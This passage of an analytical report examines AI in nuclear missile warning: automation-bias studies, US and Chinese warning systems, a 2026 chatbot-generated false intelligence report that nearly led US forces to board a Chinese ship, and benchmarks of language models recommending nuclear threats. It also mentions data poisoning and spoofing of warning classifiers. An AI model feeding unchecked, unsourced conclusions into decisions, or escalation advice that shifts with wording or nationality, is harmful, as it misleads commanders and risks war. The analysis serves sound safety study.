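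Results were more mixed in an experiment where 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Their behaviour changed when time pressure first began and stayed much the same after it was removed. In both experiments, people who relied too much on the AI in the first half tended to do so in the second. A few officers can therefore follow the software nearly every time without the average rate of automation bias showing it.

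In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) tested decisions at a pace closer to that of air defence. Seventeen people watched a simulated drone flight and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target, while a coloured marker showed the AI's advice. When the advice was right, they were correct about 87 percent of the time with a fast AI and 90 percent with a slower one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2 percent with the fast AI and 61.1 percent with the slower one. The fast AI was also less accurate, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

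The researchers then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams of eight. When the advice was wrong, the teams were 74 percent accurate with the fast AI and 100 percent accurate with the slower one. People who had followed the same instant cue made the same mistakes, so adding more of them helped less. A shared fault also misled the Patriot batteries, but here the fault was shared among the operators. The simulation did not include discussion between crew members, who might catch each other's errors or spread them.

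Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The experts were more inclined to accept the advice when it resembled their own mistaken estimate. When a person and a program make the same mistake, their agreement can look like confirmation. On the Vincennes, a program that had also identified the aircraft as an F-14 would probably have strengthened the crew's belief. Time pressure made the pathologists rely on the AI more overall but weakened their tendency to favour advice that matched their own view.

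### Remedies that researchers have tried

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice has the best support. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, and their own results suggest that it matters more when time is short. But people who have already put effort into an answer may ignore good advice. Earlier research they cite also found that time pressure can raise or lower reliance under this arrangement, depending on the task and when the pressure begins.

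A missile warning crew has about three minutes after the first satellite detection to issue its confidence report, so an officer may have time to look briefly at the raw data before the software's classification appears. The Patriot crews that fired on the F/A-18 had only seconds. Where there is time, recording the officer's first judgement would also give commanders an opinion that the software had not influenced, and give a later inquiry evidence of what the officer thought before seeing the advice.

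Explanations have a more mixed record. In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detail about the intelligence removed the gap between their trust in AI and in human officers. That is an improvement only if the AI deserves as much trust as the officers. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) reviews studies in which explanations strengthened people's existing beliefs or led them to trust a system too much. An explanation that points to evidence the officer can check, such as a missing radar track, seems safer than a fluent account of why the program is right.

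Showing officers how confident the system is could help them decide when to check its advice, and the cadets' response to descriptions of testing suggests that they would use such information. In a naval battle game, Parakh and Feigh showed half of the 26 players a confidence score based on how strongly the program preferred its chosen action. A program can strongly prefer a wrong action, so this kind of score can't replace a record of how often similar advice has proved correct.

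Training on a system's errors is the most obvious remedy suggested by the Patriot shootdowns, but it has the least direct evidence. The closest result is from an experiment that Parakh and Feigh cite, in which people checked whether a kitchen was following its rules. People whose first AI suggestion was correct relied on the AI more, and showed more automation bias, than those whose first suggestion was wrong. Showing trainees some failures early might therefore prevent misplaced trust, but it could also make them trust the system too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became distrustful of a normally reliable system after seeing it fail.

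Trainees also have to identify what caused a failure, which is difficult when several programs contribute to one result. In the naval game, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and another how many to use in attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and saw the score only at the end. After a bad result, they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. A warning crew that used one program to detect launches and another to match radar tracks could make the same mistake after a false alarm, unless someone showed it which program had failed.

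## AI in American missile warning, and China's response

American missile warning crews already use software that its maker describes as containing AI, but no public experiment like the one at West Point shows how those crews behave when the software is wrong. Public information comes mainly from contracts, press releases and officers' speeches. Chinese military researchers follow American developments, and some see them as a threat to their country's nuclear forces. The debate in both countries is largely about whether faster analysis would give a leader more minutes to think or would only make everyone act sooner.

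### What the United States has fielded, tested and planned

The best-documented system in service is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), software that processes data from the infrared warning satellites. Oxford (2025), in *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*, reports that the Space Force accepted a new version for a squadron at Buckley on 23 September 2025. An executive at SciTec, the contractor, said it uses AI and machine learning "throughout the stack" and detects "more and stealthier threats sooner". The acceptance is official, but the claims about AI and better detection are the contractor's. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and a more sensitive system can easily produce more false alarms as well as more detections.

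In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command and control. That is compatible with SciTec's claim. Regional and nuclear warning share much of their equipment, so a general upgrade may change the evidence that reaches a president even if no one has decided to add AI to nuclear command.

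Hays also notes that the Space-Based Infrared System has a formal nuclear certification, which means it has passed a rigorous process to ensure that it performs exactly as intended. Newer networks mix military and commercial satellites, and many lack this certification. Hays asks how officers should weigh a report from such a network, when a report from the certified satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. This question is becoming more pressing as the Space Force prepares to field a new warning network. It has already retired the last two satellites of the 1970s-era Defense Support Program, according to Albon (2026) in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*.

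Other projects try to distinguish missiles from everything else in the sky. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Neither account gives error rates.

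Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that NORAD's Pathfinder program fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which used to stay in separate systems, and that operators now assess threats faster. US Northern Command, which shares a headquarters with NORAD, tested AI tools for sharing data across the military in its Global Information Dominance Experiments, which began in 2020. Neither effort is evidence that software now matches a missile plume detected by satellite to a radar track in a nuclear warning.

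The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is seeking software for this work. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with a deadline of 24 September 2026, describes a system that would merge radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports, and display the result within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. Each output would include a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and the origin of the data, so an officer could see whether the radar supported a warning independently of the satellite. But the unit also wants alerts that can feed "automated workflows", which might run without anyone looking at those details. Companies are forming partnerships for similar work, including one between Northrop Grumman and the AI firm Camgian and another between BAE and Scale AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to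 AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026).

Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would need to classify launches faster than a warning crew has to. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, writes that tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence", and plans to demonstrate interceptors in orbit by 2028. Some are meant to hit a missile while its engine is still burning, which lasts only a few minutes. A warning crew now has about that long before its first confidence report. A false alarm might only waste an interceptor, but the same classification could also reach the officers advising the president.

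| Task | Programme | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing infrared satellite data | FORGE | Fielded; what the AI adds is the contractor's claim |
| Separating missiles from other objects | Northrop Grumman's software | In development in 2024 |
| Picking out trajectories in clutter | Missile Defense Agency algorithms | Tested |
| Combining data from many sensors | Pathfinder | Fielded |
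| Sharing data among commands | Global Information Dominance Experiments | Tested |
| Identifying the weapon and the attacker | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Planned |
| Directing interceptors in orbit | Golden Dome | Planned |
| Helping leaders weigh a response | Strategic Command's decision-support tools | In development, according to its commander |

The evidence for the last row comes from speeches. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, as saying in October 2024 that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". As an example, he said a month later that if the president asked how to carry out a plan, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also promised that people would make the decisions.

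Mishra and Reiner think the integration of AI into nuclear command is gaining momentum, given that the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review did not mention AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) consider it one concern among many and "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence and office work. Commanders' speeches are good evidence of what they want, but not of how money is spent. The disagreement also depends partly on whether an upgrade such as FORGE counts as nuclear.

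### How a program learns to recognise a launch

Mishra and Reiner describe the AI in existing early-warning systems as rule-based. A learning program instead has to identify for itself the features that distinguish a launch from other heat sources. A rocket plume appears suddenly, moves, and stays hot for a few minutes. The plume of a multistage missile may dim as one stage burns out and brighten again as the next ignites. By contrast, a gas flare burns in one place, and a wildfire spreads slowly.

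Developers start with thousands of recorded events that analysts have labelled as launches or something else. Each record is a series of measurements of brightness and position. The program gives each event a score between 0 and 1, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. After many rounds, launches tend to score near 1 and other events near 0. The same method can identify missile types if the labels name them, because types differ in brightness, burn time and acceleration.

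A score of 0.97 means that the event closely resembles the launches in the training data. It can be read as a 97 percent chance of a launch only if tests have shown that events with this score are launches 97 percent of the time. Even then, it is not the probability of an attack. The missile's trajectory provides more evidence of whether it is an attack, but only gradually. A missile climbs steeply at first, and no program can yet determine which of many possible destinations it is heading for. As it tilts towards its target, the software can calculate its heading and speed from successive positions and narrow the area where it might land.

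Someone must then choose the score at which the system raises an alarm. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that in one year the satellites record 1,000 launches and 20,000 harmless heat sources, and that a program performs as follows.

| Alarm threshold | Launches missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 400 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 | 96% |
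| 0.99 | 50 | 4 | 99.6% |

A theatre crew protecting soldiers might accept the lowest threshold, which gives one false alarm a day. The highest threshold misses 5 percent of launches, but it could suit nuclear warning if the program's errors were independent, because a large attack would involve hundreds of missiles and the program would be extremely unlikely to miss them all. However, if an adversary used a new engine that the program did not recognise, it could miss every missile for the same reason. The high threshold is also a poor choice against a single missile.

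Software can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) mentions a method by three Chinese researchers that combines several scans within a "prediction gate". Such methods predict where a moving object should appear in the next scan, then check for it there. If random noise appears in the right place in 1 scan out of 100, it will do so in three consecutive scans only once in a million. If each scan takes ten seconds, this check takes half a minute. The calculation fails when the cause of the false signal persists, as it did in 1983 when sunlit clouds set off a false alarm in the Soviet satellite system.

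### Why a good test score proves little about a large attack

Test launches, space launches and regional wars give developers plenty of data on single missiles and on salvos of dozens. If a program classified 1,000 recorded launches without a miss, statisticians could be 95 percent confident that its true miss rate for similar launches was below about 3 in 1,000. Rare false alarms are harder to rule out. A system could run for ten years without reporting a nonexistent mass attack and still, at the same confidence level, have a true rate of one such report every three to four years.

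Developers have only simulated data for a mass nuclear attack. They must guess how bright a new Russian or Chinese engine would look, how many missiles would leave at once, and how often their plumes would overlap on the sensor. Overlap matters because the Defense Innovation Unit admits that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". If one simulator produces both the training data and the test data, a program can score almost perfectly even when all these guesses are wrong. The KGB's model of Soviet power had a similar weakness, because no new data could contradict its makers' main assumption.

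An adversary can also exploit the program. Hays warns of data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a program learns from, and of false signals designed to deceive it. An adversary could also influence the program crudely, without hacking. Its own test launches supply much of the real data on its missiles, so it could avoid testing the flight path it intended to use in a war. An adversary hiding an attack would try to make the program miss it, but a government or group that wanted to start a war between two others would try to cause a false alarm.

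Some tests partly address this problem. Developers can remove every launch of one missile type from the training data, then see whether the program recognises that type as a missile. A separate team can write the simulator for the final test. The program can also run for years alongside the existing software, with its output hidden from the crew, so that analysts can compare the two after every launch. The Defense Innovation Unit wants companies to document their training and test data, including how they generated the data, which would help outsiders find shared assumptions. But these checks mostly measure how the program handles one unfamiliar element at a time, while a real attack might combine a new missile, damaged satellites, jammed radars and hundreds of plumes.

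### What supporters expect and what sceptics fear

Supporters say AI will bring earlier detection, less overload and more time for deliberation. The claim about overload has the most support. Warning crews sort through tens of thousands of infrared events, and Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told the 2025 symposium that TWZ covered that processing speed was probably AI's most critical benefit. Lockheed Martin, which sells such systems, likewise argues in *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) that even the most experienced operators can face more information than they can absorb. Agahi adds that AI could check sensor readings for signs of faulty equipment. Such a program might have detected the random changes in the missile counts on NORAD's outgoing messages in June 1980.

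On Blair's schedule, satellites already detect a missile about one minute after launch, so earlier detection could save no more than that minute for an ordinary long-range missile. The benefit would be greater for a faint missile that existing software would miss. More time could be saved between detection and the president's briefing, when crews classify the launch and commanders confer. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make the warning data clearer and more certain, which would allow longer conferences among more people.

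Agahi doubts that better detection leads to better decisions, because judging whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. Hays argues that human oversight often fails under time pressure and automation bias. One remedy in the study is a display that shows several courses of action and the drawbacks of each, so that leaders have to weigh them rather than simply accept or reject a recommendation.

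Neuman agrees that the program can fail. He said that nobody can tell from its output if its data are corrupted, so he wants a person in the loop to make sure the data are right. But a person who receives only the output cannot detect the corruption either. Officers were able to dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they had separate data from the sensors.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it leaves the ground, and argues that AI predictions of an imminent launch could encourage pre-emptive strikes. Such a prediction would be harder to disprove than a report of a launch. If a satellite reports missiles that do not exist, radars will detect none a few minutes later, but the absence of missiles on radar is no evidence against a prediction that an adversary will launch within the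 hour.

Sceptics also expect armed forces to use the saved minutes to act faster. The 2026 war against Iran offers some support for this view. AI cut the time needed to select targets, according to Agahi, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But speed was an aim of that campaign, while a president assessing a warning gains nothing from deciding early if waiting is possible. How the saved minutes are used therefore depends on the deadline for the decision and on who can change it.

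### When faster analysis gives a president more time

The table applies assumed time savings to Blair's schedule for a Russian attack, which puts radar confirmation in the 15th minute. Software cannot make that confirmation much earlier, because the missiles must first come within the radars' view.

| Change | Briefing (minute) | Latest order (minute) | Time to deliberate | Time left after radar confirmation |
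|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 17 | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| AI saves 4 minutes before the briefing | 6 | 17 | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| AI saves the same 4 minutes, but advisers press for an answer within 7 | 6 | 13 | 7 minutes | None |
| Software saves 2 minutes in sending the order | 10 | 19 | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |

Faster analysis gives the president four more minutes if the deadline stays the same. But all four come before the radars have confirmed anything, so the president has evidence from only one kind of sensor during that time. The president can still use the minutes to call advisers, ask about recent intelligence or contact the other government.

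If advisers press for an answer within seven minutes of the briefing, as they would have to today, the president decides at minute 13 and may never see the radar evidence. They would have reason to press, because an earlier order would leave a margin for delays in transmission and for warheads that arrive sooner than predicted. A program that reported an attack with 99 percent confidence would also make waiting for the radars seem unnecessary.

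The most valuable time saving in the table comes after the president's decision, where Neuman wants AI to find the fastest secure route for sending the order to the forces. If that saved two minutes, the president could decide two minutes later and would have twice as long to consider both kinds of evidence. The benefit disappears if commanders use faster transmission to launch sooner.

When missiles have shorter flights, the case for using AI is stronger, but using it is also riskier. If a submarine's missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, the president has only about one minute between the first confidence report and the deadline for an order. If software halved the three minutes the crew takes after detection, the president would have about two and a half minutes. The decision would almost certainly rest on the software's reading of the satellite data, with no time for anyone to check it.

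### The Chinese scenario of a 90-second decision

On 23 November 2026, Chris Buckley reported in The New York Times on more than 100 recent Chinese studies of AI and military power, along with interviews with experts and former American officials. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from the usual 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* clarifies that the 90 seconds are the time the Americans would take to decide in a hypothetical scenario, not the warning time China would have.

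The figure is a weak estimate. The 15 to 30 minutes look more like the warning time for an intercontinental attack, for which Hays gives the same range, than the time a president has to decide, which is only part of that warning time. An American response to an incoming attack could fit into 90 seconds only if the president skipped the radar confirmation and almost all of the conference. None of the American programmes described above requires that.

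The number makes more sense as an expression of fear of an American first strike. China relies on enough of its missiles surviving an attack for it to retaliate. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that China worries about the United States striking as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a report on a Taiwanese news site. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing said the risks weighed heavily in China's strategic calculations. He grouped AI reconnaissance and precision strikes with missile defence, which could stop the few missiles that survived.

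A timeline for both countries shows what a faster American decision would change. It assumes a 30-minute flight and detection one minute after launch. It omits the time needed to send the order, which would be the same in both cases.

| Event | If the US decision takes 30 minutes | If it takes 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| American sensors find a Chinese launcher | Minute 0 | Minute 0 |
| The president orders a strike and missiles launch | Minute 30 | Minute 1.5 |
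| Chinese satellites detect the launch | Minute 31 | Minute 2.5 |
| Warheads arrive | Minute 60 | Minute 31.5 |
| Time China has between detection and impact | 29 minutes | 29 minutes |

A faster American decision would leave Chinese leaders just as long to assess the warning, because the missiles' flight time would be the same. But they would lose the 28.5 minutes before the launch, when they might have noticed American preparations or moved their forces. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 40 kilometres before the warheads arrived with the slower decision, and 21 kilometres with the faster one. Even 21 kilometres would put it out of reach of a warhead aimed at its original position. To destroy the launcher, the United States would have to keep tracking it and redirect the weapon in flight, or attack from much closer. Better tracking therefore threatens mobile missiles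 more than a faster decision does.

La Nouvelle Tribune notes that Buckley's investigation reports fears and forecasts, not proof that AI can already find hidden or mobile missiles, and includes no official statement from Beijing. But even exaggerated fears can change policy. In June 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reported that Chinese analysts saw AI in American nuclear command as a threat to China's ability to retaliate. One Chinese institute expected China to respond by making its nuclear forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences.

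### China's own move towards launch on warning

China used to plan on absorbing a nuclear attack before responding. It stored warheads apart from missiles, and early warning mattered little. Defence24's *Launch on warning* traces China's shift toward launching on warning through the Pentagon's annual reports. In 2019 the Pentagon said Chinese military writers were interested in the idea. In 2023 it said China was implementing an "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese term for launch on warning.

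China already has the sensors for this. Defence24 cites estimates of three to five infrared satellites, stationed over the Indian Ocean, the South China Sea and the Pacific, and at least seven large radars at six sites. There are so few satellites that losing one could blind the whole network. Part of the missile force now stays on constant alert. Kimball adds that, according to the Pentagon's December 2025 report, China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in a test a year earlier, which suggests that it could fire missiles from many silos rapidly.

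China therefore has the two kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology requires, but may not have time to use both. According to Chinese reports, the radars have a range of about 4,000 kilometres. A missile that flies 10,000 kilometres in 30 minutes covers the last 4,000 in roughly 12, so a radar near the target would detect it about 18 minutes after launch at the earliest. Blair allows the United States ten minutes between an order and the last launch. If China needed the same, its leader would have to decide within 20 minutes of the incoming missile's launch. That would leave about two minutes with both kinds of evidence, much like the American worst case.

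Richter and Tom think China probably does not require two independent confirmations before a nuclear launch. Chinese researchers want to speed up missile detection by using machine learning to fuse data from many sensors, and some expect AI to sort real alarms from false ones without slowing the response. Fusing the data can hide which sensor detected what. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed threats. More recently, the Chinese military praised the head of a Rocket Force research office for removing security measures that slowed command procedures.

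This evidence is limited because engineers publish on detection methods, while every country keeps its rules for authorising a nuclear launch secret. A study of journals would therefore find little about safeguards even if China had strict ones. Richter and Tom accept that they cannot judge with high confidence, and that fusing sensor data does not rule out checking each sensor separately. They also think it unlikely that China has automated retaliation.

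Chinese specialists have raised similar concerns. In 2021 an expert writing in the military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Clubic reports that in 2026 two Chinese military institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

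Each country's preparations can leave the other's leaders with less time to decide. If Chinese leaders believe that an American strike could come with no visible preparation, they have a reason to keep more missiles ready and to act on the first satellite report. An American president who knows this has a reason to worry that a false alarm in China could start a real attack, and to want faster warning. Better software in either country could reduce its own false alarms while still leaving both countries' leaders with less time.

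### Whether to stop planning to launch on warning

Some critics would remove the deadline by having the United States give up launch on warning. Bruce Blair, whose schedule appears above, argued for this for years, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has campaigned for it. A president who did not intend to fire before the attack arrived could wait for radar confirmation, and then for evidence of explosions. An AI error might still cause bombers to take off or the president to move to a shelter, but it could not by itself lead to a launch within minutes. Warning software would still help protect people and command posts.

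Defenders of the current posture answer that if an adversary knew the United States would wait, it might hope to destroy American missiles in their silos. According to Hays, the United States deliberately does not reveal whether it would fire on warning, after the first explosions or after the whole attack. American submarines would survive an attack on the silos, which weakens the defenders' argument. Hays does not call for an end to launch on warning, but argues that the ability to strike back should rest on redundancy and resilience rather than fast reactions.

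If AI makes China's mobile missiles easier to find, fewer would survive to retaliate, so waiting would be a harder choice for China. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. Submarines could make waiting safer for China, as they do for the United States, if they stay hidden. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss whether future AI could make submarines easy to find. If it did, neither country could rely on its submarines, the forces that best allow a leader to ignore the first alarm.

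## Language models as analysts: a false report in 2026 and tests of model advice

Satellites and radars show officers what is in the air, but most evidence about an adversary's plans reaches leaders as text. American analysts now use chatbots and other language models to search that text and write reports from it. In spring 2026 one such report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board it. Researchers have also tested what language models recommend in nuclear crises and found that the advice varies by model, by country and even when the same question is repeated. Such software could help write the summary a president hears, though neither the incident nor the tests involved missile warning.

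### The report on the Chinese ship

CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises the CNN account in detail. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

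The United States was at war with Iran, partly over Iran's nuclear programme, so a reported shipment of nuclear parts to the region matched what American officers already feared. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air before officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

This account rests on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. Later accounts differ on the source of the wrong identification. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst, and Ynetnews to the chatbot. Both could be right, since the analyst adopted the chatbot's answer.

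### Where the checks were missing

| Step | Check that was missing or worked |
|---|---|
| The analyst asks the chatbot about the manifest | Missing: no account mentions anyone comparing the answer with the manifest |
| The analyst uses AI to format the finding | Missing: the finished report apparently gave no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| The report circulates | Missing: the US government has no single rule for verifying AI-generated information |
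| Forces prepare to board | Missing: aircraft took off before anyone had re-examined the evidence |
| Officials re-examine the report | Worked, but only shortly before the boarding |

The analyst's failure to catch the error fits a wider pattern. Defense One cites research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it.

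Such trust is risky because real threats are rare. Suppose analysts ask a chatbot about 10,000 manifests, one ship is carrying weapons parts, and the chatbot wrongly flags 1 harmless ship in 1,000. The chatbot would produce about ten false reports and at most one true one. An analyst who had seen it handle hundreds of manifests correctly would still have good reason to doubt an alarming answer.

The formatting probably did the most damage. An analyst using a chatbot can see that the answer came from one, but in the standard format it looked like the reports that commanders are used to treating as reliable. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the operation went ahead until officials found out that AI had generated the report. If that account is right, a first-page label saying so might have prompted the same check much earlier.

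Nobody has said publicly what led officials to take a second look, so it is unclear whether a procedure worked or someone happened to be suspicious. One of CNN's sources said this was not the only such case. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, so a check that one office requires may be missing in another.

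### Keeping a conclusion tied to its sources

A better report would have separated what the manifest listed, what the signals intelligence added and what the chatbot inferred from them. If the manifest listed metal tubes, for example, the report could have quoted that entry and marked "for a nuclear weapons programme" as the chatbot's unverified inference. A commander could then have seen that the alarming claim was the least supported part of the report.

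Officers cannot rely on a language model to supply these links, because it can invent a source as easily as a fact. The software around the model should record which documents it retrieved, and a person should open the relevant ones before anyone acts on the conclusion. Checking them takes time, but only a few claims in a long report are likely to lead to military action.

The links to sources are also useful after a report goes out. The analyst's chatbot drew on government databases. If the false report had entered one of them, another analyst's chatbot could have retrieved it and presented it as a second source. The second report would then have repeated the first one's error, so their agreement would not have been evidence that either was right. With the links, whoever withdrew the first report could also find every later one that relied on it.

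Direct sensor data exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Access to the original documents serves the same purpose for a written report. The Defense Innovation Unit requires new threat-assessment software to show where its data came from, but this requirement would not cover an analyst who pastes a manifest into a chatbot.

### What eight models recommended

The ship incident involved one answer from an unidentified chatbot, so it doesn't show how often models go wrong. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company whose business includes military work.

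Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis. The rest concern arms control, other countries' nuclear programmes and whether to build nuclear weapons. In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the real countries in each scenario, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, and posed each version five times with the options in random order.

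| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | All five runs agreed | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | Under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
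| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |

The first two columns of figures show shares of answers to the escalation questions, and the last two show shares of the questions themselves. Almost all the nuclear answers were threats, which are not necessarily reckless, since deterrence depends on threatening retaliation. No human experts answered the same questions, so the researchers cannot say whether 8 percent is too low or 23 percent too high.

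Models that gave cautious advice in a crisis did not always give cautious advice on other subjects. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A military that chose a model based on one kind of test could therefore be surprised by its advice on other subjects.

### Different answers to the same question

Across all eight models, the five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

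Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of its answers to a particular question. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. If five officers each ask once, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will see it. They might then bring contradictory advice to a meeting, each believing that the model consistently gives the answer they received. An official who already wanted to make a nuclear threat could also keep asking until the model recommended one.

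Asking a model the same question several times and reporting the spread of answers would expose this problem, but the runs can still agree on a wrong answer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. The chatbot in the ship incident might have misidentified the cargo the same way each time if asked five times.

Small changes in wording also affected some models' answers. Jensen and colleagues added sentences stating that the country's survival was at risk and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear answers rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

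*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found a much larger effect from language. Nine models advised a fictional country that could destroy a defenceless opponent at no risk to itself. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40 percent of runs in English and 0 percent in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 percent. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs in every language.

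Touchent presented the task as a board game, because some models refuse to answer a direct question about nuclear use, and told the model that its leaders expected to win. The launch rates are therefore poor estimates of what a model would advise in a real crisis. But the experiment shows that an instruction unrelated to the strategic situation can reverse the advice.

### When the advice depends on the country

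Seven of the eight models in the benchmark chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The exception was Claude, which chose them most often when advising Pakistan and France. The average rate across all the models was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan, 17 percent for Russia and France, and 10 percent for the United States. GLM's rate ranged from 55 percent for North Korea to under 10 percent for Israel.

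Jensen and colleagues warn against calling these differences bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model that advises Pakistan to make a nuclear threat may be applying that country's actual strategy. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

However, the models' recommendations may reflect what people expect a country to do rather than what it should do. The researchers asked for a recommendation, and a reputation for making threats does not make a threat wise for North Korea if the same threat would be unwise for France. The same tendency could affect the answer an American analyst gets when asking a model what North Korea is about to do. If the model rates North Korean threats as likely because so much of its training text describes them, it might classify an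 ambiguous move as the start of one. The benchmark cannot show whether that rating is accurate or exaggerated.

The results of an informal test of newer models are harder to explain strategically. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Only the enemy's nationality changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recommended the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 when French, 26 when Russian and 27 when Chinese or Iranian.

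The risk of retaliation might explain the model's caution about American civilians, but it doesn't easily explain why the model was twice as willing to kill Russian civilians as French ones, since Russia has far more nuclear weapons than France. The difference looks more like bias, but the finding comes from a blog post with few runs. It also did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same family, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

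### Payne's simulated crises

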